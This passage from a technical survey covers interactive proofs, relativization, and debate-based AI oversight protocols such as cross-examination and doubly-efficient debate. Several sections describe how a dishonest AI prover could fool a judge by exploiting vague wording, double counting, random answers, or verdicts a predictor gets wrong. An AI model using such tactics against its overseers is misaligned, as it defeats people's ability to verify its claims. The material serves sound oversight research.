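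Aydınlıoğlu and Bach show that every result Aaronson and Wigderson classed as algebrizing has an affinely relativizing proof, although they have to restate the theorem that NEXP = MIP. They also show that no such proof exists for any of the statements about classical computation that Aaronson and Wigderson had shown to be beyond algebrizing proofs, including NEXP ⊄ P/poly. PSPACE and IP are equal relative to the affine extension of any oracle, even when the computation being checked can query the extension itself.

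The averaging trick does not work over the fields with 2^k elements because they have characteristic 2, but queries over these fields can still reveal whether the oracle contains an odd number of strings of length n. Setting all n variables to the same value t turns the multilinear extension into a polynomial in t of degree at most n, whose coefficient of t^n is 1 exactly when the number of strings is odd. For the clause with twenty optional phrases, 21 queries are enough to find this coefficient.

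### The barriers from Missing-String

The most recent results concern circuit lower bounds rather than verification. In the Missing-String problem, which Nikhil Vyas and Ryan Williams introduced in 2023, the task is to output an n-bit string that is missing from a given list of such strings. If the list contains the truth tables of all functions with small circuits, any missing string is the truth table of a function that has no small circuit. When Missing-String is hard for algorithms that can only query the list, relativizing proofs of circuit lower bounds face a barrier.

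Finding a missing string is easy when the list is split between Alice and Bob, so this version of the problem does not give an algebrization barrier. Suppose each has 1,000 strings of twenty bits. Alice tells Bob how many of hers begin with 0, Bob adds his own count, and they continue in a half that has fewer listed strings than possible ones. After twenty steps and about 220 bits, they have found a missing string.

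Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, make the problem harder. Alice and Bob each hold m strings of n bits, and they must find a string that is not the bitwise XOR of any of Alice's strings with any of Bob's. A random guess usually works. If each holds 1,000 forty-bit strings, it fails less than once in a million tries. But a circuit lower bound needs one particular function, so Alice and Bob must find the same string in most runs. Chen and colleagues prove that to do this they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to m/n, which is exponential in n if m is.

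They derive three barriers:

- BPE is the version of BPP with time 2^O(n). For some oracle, every problem in BPE^Õ has circuits of linear size that query only O. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result for extensions of degree 2, and the new one holds for multilinear extensions, so it also limits affinely relativizing proofs.
- PostBPE also lets the machine discard runs that fail some test, even if almost all of them do. Known algebrizing proofs show that this class has problems without polynomial-size circuits at infinitely many input lengths. Extending this to all large lengths requires other techniques, even for a linear bound.
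- MA_E is the version of MA with time 2^O(n). The known lower bound for it reaches only circuit sizes h(n) for which h(h(n)) stays below about 2^n. For a natural subclass that contains the known hard problem, algebrizing proofs cannot go further. Whether they can for all of MA_E is still open.

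## 2018 to 2020: Two competing provers and proofs that hold for every oracle

A single prover who wants a false claim accepted has no reason to mention the one verdict that refutes it, but a competing prover does. In 2018, *AI safety via debate* proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.

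In one example, two agents debate where to go on vacation, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for the right answer includes every argument about every destination, but the judge follows only one line of argument. An agent who abandons this line and suggests Hawaii instead loses.

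### A game on a quantified formula

Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H. One agent picks x to make H output 1 (yes) on a question q, and the other then picks y to make it output 0 (no). The first agent can force a 1 exactly when there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Every further move adds a quantifier to this condition. A fixed number n of moves gives the n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, and polynomially many moves give TQBF, and therefore PSPACE.

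The same game works when the formula contains an oracle gate. Suppose a seller and a buyer are negotiating a contract. The seller decides whether to include a liability cap (x1), the buyer decides whether to shorten the notice period (y), and the seller decides whether to add an arbitration clause (x2). O is the lawyer's verdict on the result. A cap and an arbitration clause together would exceed the permitted length, which a program can check. The claim is that the seller can always end up with an acceptable contract:

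there is an x1 such that for every y there is an x2 such that O(x1, y, x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2).

| x1 (cap) | y (shorter notice) | x2 (arbitration) | Lawyer accepts | Short enough | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | true |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | false |
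| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | false |

The proponent, who argues that the claim is true, chooses x1 and x2, and the opponent chooses y. The proponent can win by leaving out the cap and then adding arbitration only if the opponent shortens the notice period. If the opponent shortens it, the moves are 0, 1, 1. The judge asks the lawyer about this one contract, hears that it is acceptable, and declares the proponent the winner.

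If the lawyer also rejects the contract 0, 1, 1, that one change makes the claim false, because the opponent can then win by shortening the notice period after either opening move. In Fortnow and Sipser's proof, a single prover fools the verifier by not mentioning a changed verdict, but here the opponent's best move leads directly to the changed verdict.

The table has only eight rows, but a hundred yes-or-no amendments would give 2^100 possible contracts. The judge would still read a hundred moves and ask for one verdict.

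### Why the theorem holds for every oracle

In the sumcheck run with an oracle gate, the verifier needed the value of O at (5, 7), which doesn't correspond to any contract. In a debate, the players choose only zeros and ones, so the judge always asks about an actual contract, and there is no need for a polynomial for the lawyer's verdicts.

Deciding whether quantified formulas with O gates are true is complete for PSPACE^O, so debates can decide every problem in that class. Debates cannot decide anything more, as with ordinary interactive proofs, because a machine with polynomial memory can try all possible moves and make the judge's queries itself. Debate therefore equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, as long as queries have polynomial length. Russell and Sundaram gave this result in 1993, with only the words "By simulation" as proof.

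A debate can also settle whether an oracle contains an odd number of strings. For almost every oracle, no single prover can do this. *AI safety via debate* describes how to count the primes up to a given number, and the same method can count a lawyer's objections. Suppose the proponent claims that the lawyer objects to 3 of the 1,048,576 wordings of a clause with twenty optional phrases.

1. The proponent states how many of these wordings include a particular phrase and how many leave it out, for example 2 and 1. The judge checks that the numbers add up to 3.
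2. The opponent picks one of the two numbers to dispute.
3. The proponent splits the disputed group by another phrase, and the players continue in the same way.
4. After twenty rounds, one wording remains. The judge asks the lawyer about it.

If the total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers in every round is wrong, and the opponent can always pick a wrong one. The last claim is then false, and one verdict shows that. If the total is right, the proponent can give correct numbers throughout and wins whatever the opponent picks.

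The protocol for the class IPP halves a long computation in a similar way, but a coin toss picks which half to check, and the judge may miss a false claim almost every time. If a skilled opponent picks the half instead, the judge always catches the false claim. The proponent's descriptions of the machine's memory must include any oracle query, so the length of queries matters.

The theorem does not guarantee that the judge will need only one verdict or can skip most of the transcript. A quantified formula with 2,000 oracle gates can require 2,000 verdicts if the judge evaluates it directly. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge without an oracle needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any problem in PSPACE. A judge with an oracle must still read enough to know which wording to ask about.

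### What the judge has to assume

An ordinary interactive proof protects the verifier from a malicious prover without anyone else's help. In a debate, the judge relies on the opponent. The definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave in 2023 makes this explicit, using two thresholds c and s with c > 1/2 > s:

- If the claim is true, an honest proponent makes the judge accept with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
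- If the claim is false, an honest opponent keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever the proponent does.

Either player may therefore be malicious, but whichever player is on the correct side has to be honest and play well. In the version of the contract game where the claim is false, suppose the proponent leaves out the cap and the opponent carelessly keeps the long notice period. The proponent then leaves out arbitration, the lawyer accepts the contract, and the judge accepts a false claim.

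In larger games, a weak opponent is almost useless. If the lawyer objects to exactly one of the 1,048,576 wordings, an opponent who names a wording at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Russell and Sundaram's result about random moves generalizes this. For every oracle, a debate against a player who moves at random can decide only what a single prover can.

A proponent can also lose a debate over a true claim by making a bad move, such as including the cap in the first version of the contract game. Ordinary interactive proofs have the same weakness, since an incompetent prover can fail to convince the verifier of something true.

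The players must also be rewarded for opposite outcomes. If training rewarded both of them when the judge accepted, the opponent would have no reason to shorten the notice period. Making the game zero-sum removes this shared incentive within the game, but the theorem does not cover whether training will produce agents that play it well. *AI safety via debate* proposes training by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which it treats as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

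The paper's own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that received only a few pixels. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. This is encouraging, but the agents could only reveal pixels that were really in the image, whereas debaters who use ordinary language can make ambiguous statements.

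### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI, describes how much trouble this caused. Pairs of people debated physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, in front of a judge who did not know the subject. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

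In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject. So the researchers made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and continue with only that claim. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, which let the dishonest debater leave important words vague and settle their meaning later.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are four primes up to 10, but a dishonest debater claims there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first number, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Either answer looks fine by itself, and the judge never sees that the debater has counted 5 twice.

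Cross-examination prevents this by letting a debater question a copy of the other debater from the moment the disputed text was written. The copy has no access to anything that happened afterwards. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. Suppose the opponent asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and then disputes one of the two numbers. If the copy says no, only 7 is left in the upper range. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and their counts no longer add up to the total.

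Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for copying, including a game between two teams of two. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but this is weak evidence because they tested their rules mostly within their own team.

### Committing to an answer nobody could write down

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In an ordinary debate about an exponentially long certificate, a dishonest proponent could make up each part when asked about it, and adapt it to the earlier questions. Cross-examination prevents this by questioning separate copies of the proponent, which cannot adapt their answers to each other.

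Suppose an insurer describes each case by forty yes-or-no facts, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible cases. The proponent claims that a rulebook could decide every case so that a lawyer would find the decisions consistent in any two cases that differ in a single fact. The certificate is that rulebook, with its 1.1 trillion decisions, and there are about 22 trillion pairs of cases to check.

1. The opponent names two cases that differ in one fact.
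2. One copy of the proponent gives the decision for one case, and another copy gives the decision for the other. Neither copy knows which other case is involved.
3. The judge asks the lawyer whether the two decisions are consistent. If they are, the proponent wins.

If a consistent rulebook exists, an honest proponent's copies can all use the same one, for example the first in alphabetical order, and every pair passes. If none exists, the copies' answers still form a rulebook, because each answer depends only on the case. That rulebook must contain an inconsistent pair, which the opponent names. To check a pair, the judge reads two decisions and asks for one verdict.

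The same method works for every problem in NEXP^O if the oracle queries are short. The certificate includes a record of the exponentially long computation that checks it, and copies of the proponent answer questions about individual entries. The opponent points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step, querying O if necessary. Since the judge queries O only on strings of bits, the proof holds for every oracle.

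If only the proponent can be questioned in this way, debate can only decide problems in NEXP^O, because a machine with exponential time can guess the proponent's answers to all possible questions and then try every move by the opponent.

A dishonest proponent might try to evade questioning by having its copies answer at random. The rules guard against this by letting a debater ask the same question several times, for example ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If copies give a certain answer half the time, it appears at least once in ten tries with a probability of 99.9 percent. Repeated questioning can also hurt honest debaters, because if their copies make a mistake in 1 percent of answers, ten tries produce at least one mistake almost 10 percent of the time.

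The separated provers in the proof of MIP = NEXP also commit to a fixed certificate, but neither has a reason to point out a mistake, and a random test would almost certainly miss a single inconsistent pair among 22 trillion. The proof solves this problem with polynomials, including one that represents the check itself. That polynomial is not available when the lawyer does the checking.

Cross-examination replaces this algebra with a very capable opponent. The opponent has to predict what the proponent's copies would say about any case, then find two inconsistent answers without a written list to search. The prediction is plausible if both debaters are copies of the same model. The search is much less plausible, and Barnes and colleagues already worried about arguments too big for either debater to understand. Later work on debates with polynomial-time provers addresses this problem.

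### Pointers and still larger classes

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks other training proposals similarly, assigning P to learning by imitation, PSPACE to debate without cross-examination, and EXP to several schemes in which the model in training helps a human.

With a further addition, debate can reach RE, the class of problems where a finite computation, however long, can confirm each yes answer. One such problem is whether a given program ever stops. The proponent commits to a table that records the whole run, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. The table may be so large that the judge could not even read a row number, so the judge uses pointers, which are labels that stand for a cell and can move one row or column at a time.

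The opponent points to a cell that it says is wrong. The judge moves the pointer to the neighbouring cells in the row above, asks for their contents, and checks whether the disputed cell follows from them. This takes little work even for an enormous table. If the program never stops, every table that shows it stopping has a wrong cell somewhere. The judge must be able to trust the pointer's movements, and any oracle queries in the run must be short enough for the judge to make. No real computer has room for tables of unlimited size, so this construction is only of theoretical interest.

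In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues used algebraic methods to prove that a polynomial-time verifier can also check every problem in RE by questioning two provers who share entangled quantum bits but cannot communicate. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which wants proofs about AI safety to relativize, compares the provers each complexity class needs with and without that requirement.

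| Problems to verify | Provers needed if the proof does not have to relativize | Provers needed if it does |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may be malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can be queried like oracles |
| RE | Two provers who may collude and share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers to a memory of any size |

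The team left open whether cooperating provers could reach PSPACE in a relativizing way without reaching all of NEXP, but thought it unlikely. Fortnow's 1989 argument seems to rule this out when all the provers want the verifier to accept, because it works for any number of them. At least one prover needs a reason to show the verifier the string that makes the claim false.

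## 2020 to 2025: Why one prover cannot save on oracle queries in general

The hard claims so far mostly involved exponentially many wordings. The remaining question is whether a prover can reduce the number of verdicts needed for the contract with 2,000 clauses. With an arbitrary oracle, a single prover can save very few.

### A lower bound for parity

Let the claim be that the oracle O answers 1 on an odd number of T given strings. Let V be a verifier that makes at most q queries to O and meets the usual thresholds, with acceptance probability at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones. The argument about changing one oracle answer, which Fortnow and Sipser used on exponentially many strings, gives a lower bound on q.

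Suppose the number of 1s is odd. As before, there is a string z that V queries with probability at most q/T. Flipping the answer on z makes the claim false, but a cheating prover who acts as if nothing had changed still gets V to accept with probability at least 2/3 − q/T.

Soundness requires 2/3 − q/T to be at most 1/3, so q must be at least T/3. For T = 900, V needs at least 300 queries.

If the honest prover must convince V every time, the condition becomes 1 − q/T ≤ 1/3, and the minimum rises to 600 queries. This number is also enough. The prover sends a list of all 900 answers, and V checks that the list has an odd number of 1s and compares 600 random entries with O. If the claim is false, at least one entry is wrong, and V finds it with probability at least 2/3. This saves a third of the queries, but only because V is allowed to accept a false claim with probability up to 1/3. Reducing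 that probability to 1 percent requires 891 queries.

Limiting the prover's computing time does not help. The cheating prover does the same work as the honest one with a single answer replaced, so if the honest prover is efficient, the cheating prover is too. If O is random, the cheating prover can pick z at random without knowing which string V is unlikely to query, because on average V queries z with probability at most q/T.

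This matters because many protocols, called interactive arguments, are guaranteed to be sound only against provers with limited computing time. These protocols can use cryptographic tools such as commitments. With a commitment, the prover sends a short message that prevents it from later changing its list of 900 answers. But the list may contain a wrong answer from the start, and the commitment does not ensure that the answers match the oracle's.

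The claim about the contract is that the lawyer accepts all 2,000 clauses. Changing one verdict makes this false, so the same argument gives a minimum of 667 verdicts. If the verifier asks for only twenty verdicts and an honest prover always convinces it, at least one clause reaches the lawyer with probability at most 1 percent. A contract that is bad only in that clause can then pass at least 99 percent of the time. Checking twenty clauses at random, without a prover, would also catch the bad clause 1 percent of the time.

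The opposite claim, that the contract contains a bad clause, is easy to verify because the prover can name the clause and the lawyer can confirm it with one verdict. Parity takes many verdicts to verify, whether the claim is odd or even, because changing any single verdict flips it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al.) attributes the high query count to unstable outputs, which depend on every oracle answer being correct. The bound does not cover computations whose output stays the same when a few answers are wrong.

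Complexity theorists had studied similar questions for decision trees, procedures measured only by how many bits of the input they query. *Arthur-Merlin Games in Boolean Decision Trees* (1997) proved lower bounds for decision trees that combine randomness with help from a prover, with and without a limit on message length.

### Proofs about hash functions

Cryptographers ran into the same problem with hash functions, which turn a text into a short string that looks random. Suppose a prover must show that it has applied a hash function n times in a row. The usual proof systems need a circuit for the whole computation, which is n times as large as the circuit for the hash function. If the PCP theorem held with the hash function as an oracle, the work needed for the proof would not depend on the hash function's circuit.

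Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, asked which oracles allow this. They count a proof as useful only if it improves on a trivial method. For a deterministic computation of t steps, the verifier can simply run the computation itself, so a useful proof must let it run in time that grows more slowly than t. For a nondeterministic computation, the verifier can read and check the whole certificate, which may have about t bits, so the number of bits it reads from a useful proof must grow more slowly than t. In this second case, the verifier may still run for any polynomial time and make as many oracle queries as that time allows.

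They study three kinds of oracle:

- Random functions, which have no structure at all. Here they rule out both kinds of savings.
- Random groups. The oracle gives the elements of a group random labels, so a machine can combine elements but learns nothing from how they are written. Here they rule out savings for nondeterministic computations.
- Random polynomials of low degree over a finite field. Here too they rule out savings for nondeterministic computations.

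The results cover PCPs, ordinary interactive proofs, and interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each. For random functions, the impossibility holds for almost every oracle. Hartmanis and colleagues had claimed this only for verifiers that read O(log n) bits of a PCP.

The result on polynomials is consistent with the theorem that PSPACE^O lies in IP^Õ for every low-degree extension Õ. In that theorem, the verifier may read any polynomial number of bits, whereas Chiesa and Liu ask whether it can read fewer bits than the certificate has.

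Chiesa and Liu show that savings for nondeterministic computations remain impossible even when the oracle is not perfectly random, as long as its distribution is within 1/(3e), about 0.12, of the uniform one. The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A lawyer's verdicts are much too predictable for this range, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

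Cryptographers can also stop treating a hash function as a black box and use its code. Paul Valiant needed a PCP for a computation that queried a random oracle, so he replaced the oracle with the program of an actual hash function. Others have designed special hash functions with small circuits. Chiesa and Liu take their results as strong evidence that this work is necessary. This approach is unavailable for the contract because nobody has a circuit for the lawyer.

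### Why a short argument is not enough

Chiesa and Liu's theorems apply to proofs that are sound against every prover, however powerful. That left some hope for succinct arguments, which are sound only against efficient provers and whose messages are much shorter than the certificate. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to build them for every problem in NP from a collision-resistant hash function, meaning that nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. The prover writes out a PCP, commits to it with the hash function, and reveals only the few bits the verifier asks for.

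Since PCPs fail relative to a random oracle, the popular belief was that succinct arguments fail too. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, point out that this inference is unreliable. For random low-degree polynomials, PCPs fail and succinct arguments exist anyway. They therefore proved the result for random oracles directly, and published it in 2025. It has two parts:

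- For some deterministic computations of t steps, no argument works if the number of oracle queries the verifier makes grows more slowly than t.
- For some nondeterministic computations of t steps, no argument works if its length grows more slowly than t.

Both parts hold even if cheating provers have limited time and queries, and similar results hold for interactive arguments. The trivial methods, in which either the verifier runs the computation or the prover sends the whole certificate, are therefore the best possible in general, up to a constant factor. Parity shows why the first part is true, but showing the second requires a different problem.

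*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes this problem as a table with one row for each m-bit string w, and m columns. The entry in row w and column i is the first bit of the oracle's answer to w followed by i. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the certificate is the label w of such a row.

As in the earlier example of a clause and a list of disputes, the rows could be wordings and the columns disputes, with a zero wherever the wording would win. Confirming that a wording wins every dispute takes m verdicts, but finding one that does is infeasible, because each row of a random table is all zeros with probability 2^−m. About 37 percent of random tables have no all-zero row, so the claim that a winning wording exists is false for them.

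Let V be a verifier for this claim, and suppose that the honest prover always convinces it. A cheating prover can proceed as follows.

1. The oracle f is random and has no row of zeros, so the claim is false.
2. The prover picks a row w at random and pretends that all its entries are zero. Call this imaginary oracle f′. Relative to f′, the claim is true and w is a certificate.
3. The prover runs the honest prover's program on w and answers its oracle queries from f′.
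4. V queries the real oracle f, but f and f′ differ only in row w. If V never queries that row, everything it sees fits a true claim about f′, and it accepts.

To be sound, V must therefore query row w with high probability. It can learn which row this is only from the prover's messages. Suppose these messages total s bits. For any fixed sequence of V's coin tosses, there are then at most 2^s possible conversations. If V makes at most q queries in each, it can query at most q × 2^s different rows across all of them, while w is chosen at random from 2^m rows.

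Suppose m = 100 and V makes a million queries. If the messages are 50 bits long, they are too short to guide those queries well, and the chance that V reaches row w is below one in a billion. To have a good chance, V needs messages of nearly 80 bits, and the prover could name the row outright with 100.

Fortnow's counterexample to the PCP theorem used a similar count, for a verifier that reads only a small part of a long proof. The argument here adds that the cheating prover is efficient, since it only has to run the honest prover's program and change the answers in one row. No assumption about what efficient provers cannot compute therefore rules it out. Guan and colleagues cite results from 1988 to 2025 for the claim that arbitrary oracle computations cannot be verified efficiently, and note that this holds even against efficient cheating provers.

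The table also limits what a prover can keep secret. Chiesa and colleagues observe that V must query row w however long the messages are, so it must know w. A company therefore cannot, in general, prove that it has a wording that wins every dispute without revealing the wording, even if the verifier does more work than the original computation. A second prover doesn't help if only the first one knows the wording, because one can merge the opponent and the judge into a single verifier, which must again learn w.

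### A random oracle with polynomial structure

These proofs change one answer or one row of the oracle and keep the rest the same. That is impossible if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. In 2022, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner's *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* used this structure to build succinct arguments for every problem in NP relative to a "low-degree random oracle".

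This oracle is a random polynomial in m variables over a finite field, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover, the verifier and the computation being checked can all query it at any point. Its values at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 are independent and random, so it contains an ordinary random oracle.

The main step replaces many oracle queries with one. Suppose the prover has a list of n points, x1 to xn, with a claimed answer for each.

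1. Both parties compute a curve g that passes through all n points. It is a polynomial in a single variable s, with g(b1) = x1, g(b2) = x2 and so on, for values b1 to bn that they agreed on beforehand.
2. The prover sends the polynomial h(s), which is supposed to give the oracle's value at every point g(s) of the curve.
3. The verifier checks that h(b1) to h(bn) match the answers on the list.
4. The verifier picks a random field element β, queries the oracle at g(β), and checks that the result is h(β).

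Take the oracle x1 + x2 − x1x2 over the field of 101 elements, which agrees with OR on zeros and ones. The list contains the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the correct answer to both is 1. The line g(s) = (s, 1 − s) passes through the first point at s = 0 and the second at s = 1. Along this line, the oracle's value is

h(s) = s + (1 − s) − s(1 − s) = 1 − s + s².

If β is 5, the verifier queries the oracle at (5, −4) and gets 5 − 4 + 20 = 21. The honest prover's polynomial also gives 1 − 5 + 25 = 21.

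A prover who claims that the answer at (1, 0) is 0 needs a different polynomial, such as 1 − s, which matches the false list. At s = 5 it gives −4 instead of 21, so the verifier rejects. Any false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with h at at most two of the 101 possible values of β.

In general, the chance that a wrong list passes is at most nmd/p, where p is the size of the field. For n = 1,000 queries to an oracle with m = 20 and d = 2, over a field with more than 2^100 elements, this bound is below 10^−25. The parity bound does not apply because the verifier's one query, at a random point on the curve, checks all 1,000 answers at once.

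But h can have up to nmd coefficients, which makes it longer than the list of answers. In the full construction, the verifier never sees h. The prover first computes a short commitment to the list and h, then queries the oracle at that commitment to get β, so it can't choose h after learning β. It then uses an ordinary succinct argument to prove that the computation accepts if the listed answers are right, and that the list and h pass the other checks. However many queries the computation made, the verifier only has to check this argument and confirm two oracle answers, β and the value at g(β).

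The result needs a collision-resistant hash function that does not depend on the oracle, provers with limited computing time, and an oracle that is a random low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues contrast this with algebrization, where the oracle may be arbitrary but only the proof system gets its extension. In their setting, everyone has the same oracle, but the theorem holds only for a particular distribution of oracles.

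Even cryptographers have trouble providing such an oracle. A trusted party or a hardware device could do it, because random low-degree polynomials can be simulated efficiently. An existing hash function rewritten as a polynomial has a degree of about 2^D, where D is the depth of its circuit. For widely used hash functions D is at least 25, so the degree is above 33 million, and the resources the argument needs grow in proportion to the degree. A human judge could not answer the query at (5, −4), for the same reason as in sumcheck.

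### Between random and learnable oracles

Barbara and colleagues leave open whether the construction for low-degree random oracles needs a limit on computing time. They conjecture that no succinct argument exists there if cheating provers have unlimited computing time and only their number of queries is limited. Their proof does not carry over, because overwriting a row of a low-degree polynomial generally does not produce another low-degree polynomial. Chiesa and Liu's theorem about PCPs does not settle the conjecture either, because it establishes the failure for specific polynomials and not for a randomly chosen one.

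It is also unknown whether chains of proofs can be built with a random oracle. Such chains are useful for blockchains and other computations that pass from one party to the next. Alice proves that her step is correct, and Bob proves that his is too and that he has checked Alice's proof. If checking a proof involves querying the random oracle, Bob's proof is about a computation that queries the oracle. Barbara and colleagues rule out the general-purpose arguments that would make such a proof easy, but some other construction might work.

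They also ask what condition determines which oracles allow succinct arguments. If an oracle is easy to learn, the parties can learn it, replace it with a program, and use an ordinary succinct argument. No general method exists for random oracles, which are impossible to predict. But an oracle doesn't have to be easy to learn to allow succinct arguments, since low-degree random oracles allow them and are also hard to learn.

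Human judgment probably lies between these extremes. A model can learn to predict most of a lawyer's verdicts, but not most of a random oracle's answers. But a model that correctly predicts 99 percent of the verdicts on a 2,000-clause contract still gets about twenty wrong, and a dishonest prover can rely on exactly those clauses.

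## 2023 to 2026: Debates that check one step of a long computation

A single prover can hide one changed verdict among 900, but an opponent who can predict the same verdicts will point it out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a general method on this idea, called doubly-efficient debate. It applies to a computation M^O of T steps, some of which are oracle queries. Prover A claims M^O accepts the input, and prover B claims it doesn't.

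Earlier theorems about debate gave both provers unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that an honest language model might then have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model can do. They therefore require that the prover on the correct side be able to win with little more work than running M once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier must do much less work than M, and ideally makes a constant number of oracle queries, however large T is.

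### Halving the disputed part

The first protocol uses configurations, the snapshots of a machine's memory that also appear in the protocol for IPP.

1. A states the configuration that M reaches after T/2 steps.
2. B says whether the error is in the first or the second half.
3. The disputed half becomes the new claim. A states its middle configuration, B picks a half again, and so on.
4. When only one step is left, the verifier checks it, with one oracle query if the step contains one.

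Twenty rounds of halving reduce a computation of 1,048,576 steps to a single step. B picks a half in each round, as the coin does in the protocol for IPP. By running M, B can always pick a half that contains an error.

In the parity problem, M reads the 900 answers in order and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If A's total is wrong, after ten rounds A is defending a false claim about a single answer, and one query to O refutes it.

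Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any computation with T steps and S cells of memory. The honest prover needs time O(T log T), the verifier needs time O(S log T) and a constant number of queries, and the prover on the correct side always wins. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum have a protocol that needs only one prover, although the verifier's time grows roughly as S². Their protocol does not work for computations with an oracle because it relies on the PCP theorem.

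With halving, the verifier has to read a whole configuration in every round. If M keeps the 2,000-clause contract in memory, the verifier reads about twenty texts of that length. A program can do this reading, since only the final query needs a lawyer, but the second protocol avoids it.

### Pointing to one line

In the second protocol, A writes down the whole trace, a line-by-line record of the computation. B then names one line it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that line depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and checks whether the line follows from them, querying O at most once. It accepts A's claim if the line is correct and rejects it otherwise.

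The honest prover again needs O(T log T) time. The verifier needs only O(l log T) time, where l is the length of an oracle query, and still makes a constant number of queries. Its running time no longer depends on how much memory M uses.

In the parity problem, each line of the trace contains one of O's answers and the parity so far. If A's total is wrong, the trace must contain either a wrong answer or a parity that doesn't follow from the line before. B finds such a line by running M and comparing. If A has changed the answer on line 417, B names that line, and the verifier detects the change with one query to O. With a single prover, the verifier needed at least 300 queries.

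For the contract, A's trace lists all 2,000 clauses with the verdict A expects for each. If the lawyer would object only to clause 1,204, B names that clause and the lawyer reads it. This takes five minutes, instead of the 167 hours needed to read every clause.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination because the verifier may read selected parts of what A has written. A can write out the trace because it has only T lines, unlike the certificates in the proof that debate reaches NEXP.

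The protocol also covers problems where A has to find a solution first. A writes down a proposed solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each step. M is the procedure for checking it, and the two provers debate the trace of M. The theorem assumes that the honest prover already has a correct solution, so it does not cover the difficulty of finding one.

### Why the proofs relativize

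Both proofs work for every oracle. A and B run M step by step and make the same queries M makes. The starting point and the rules of M determine every later step, so a trace with a false result must contain a step that breaks the rules, whatever function O is. To check a step, the verifier either applies one rule of M or queries O about a text already in the trace, so it needs no polynomial for O.

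The lower bound for parity does not apply because B tells the verifier where the changed answer is, which takes only ten bits for 900 lines.

After training, A and B still debate, but no human checks the disputed line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest trusting A's output as long as B doesn't point out a flaw. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because without the verifier's query, catching flaws depends entirely on B behaving as it did in training.

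### Judges whose answers vary

Real raters disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. This makes a trace harder to check, because a dishonest A could write down whichever possible answer suits it at every step. For example, if three in four raters think a study has a serious flaw, both "flawed" and "not flawed" are possible answers.

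In the protocol for this case, A has to state probabilities, and neither prover controls the outcome. For each step of M:

1. A states the probability p that the result of the step is 1, given the trace so far.
2. A copy of each prover supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other number. The provers add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most p, A writes 1 in the trace. Otherwise it writes 0.
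4. B may stop the debate if it thinks that p is wrong.

For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. With p = 0.75, A writes 1. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so one honest prover is enough to keep the coin fair.

If B stops the debate, the verifier asks the oracle the disputed question many times and compares the fraction of yes answers with p. It rejects A's claim if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150 times K, rounded up, and accepts it otherwise. If B never stops the debate, the verifier accepts exactly when the last bit of the trace is 1.

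The number K measures how sensitive M is to small errors. B can't detect a tiny error in a probability, and over a long computation many tiny errors could change the result. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K × (the largest difference between Pr[O(z) = 1] and Pr[O′(z) = 1] for any question z).

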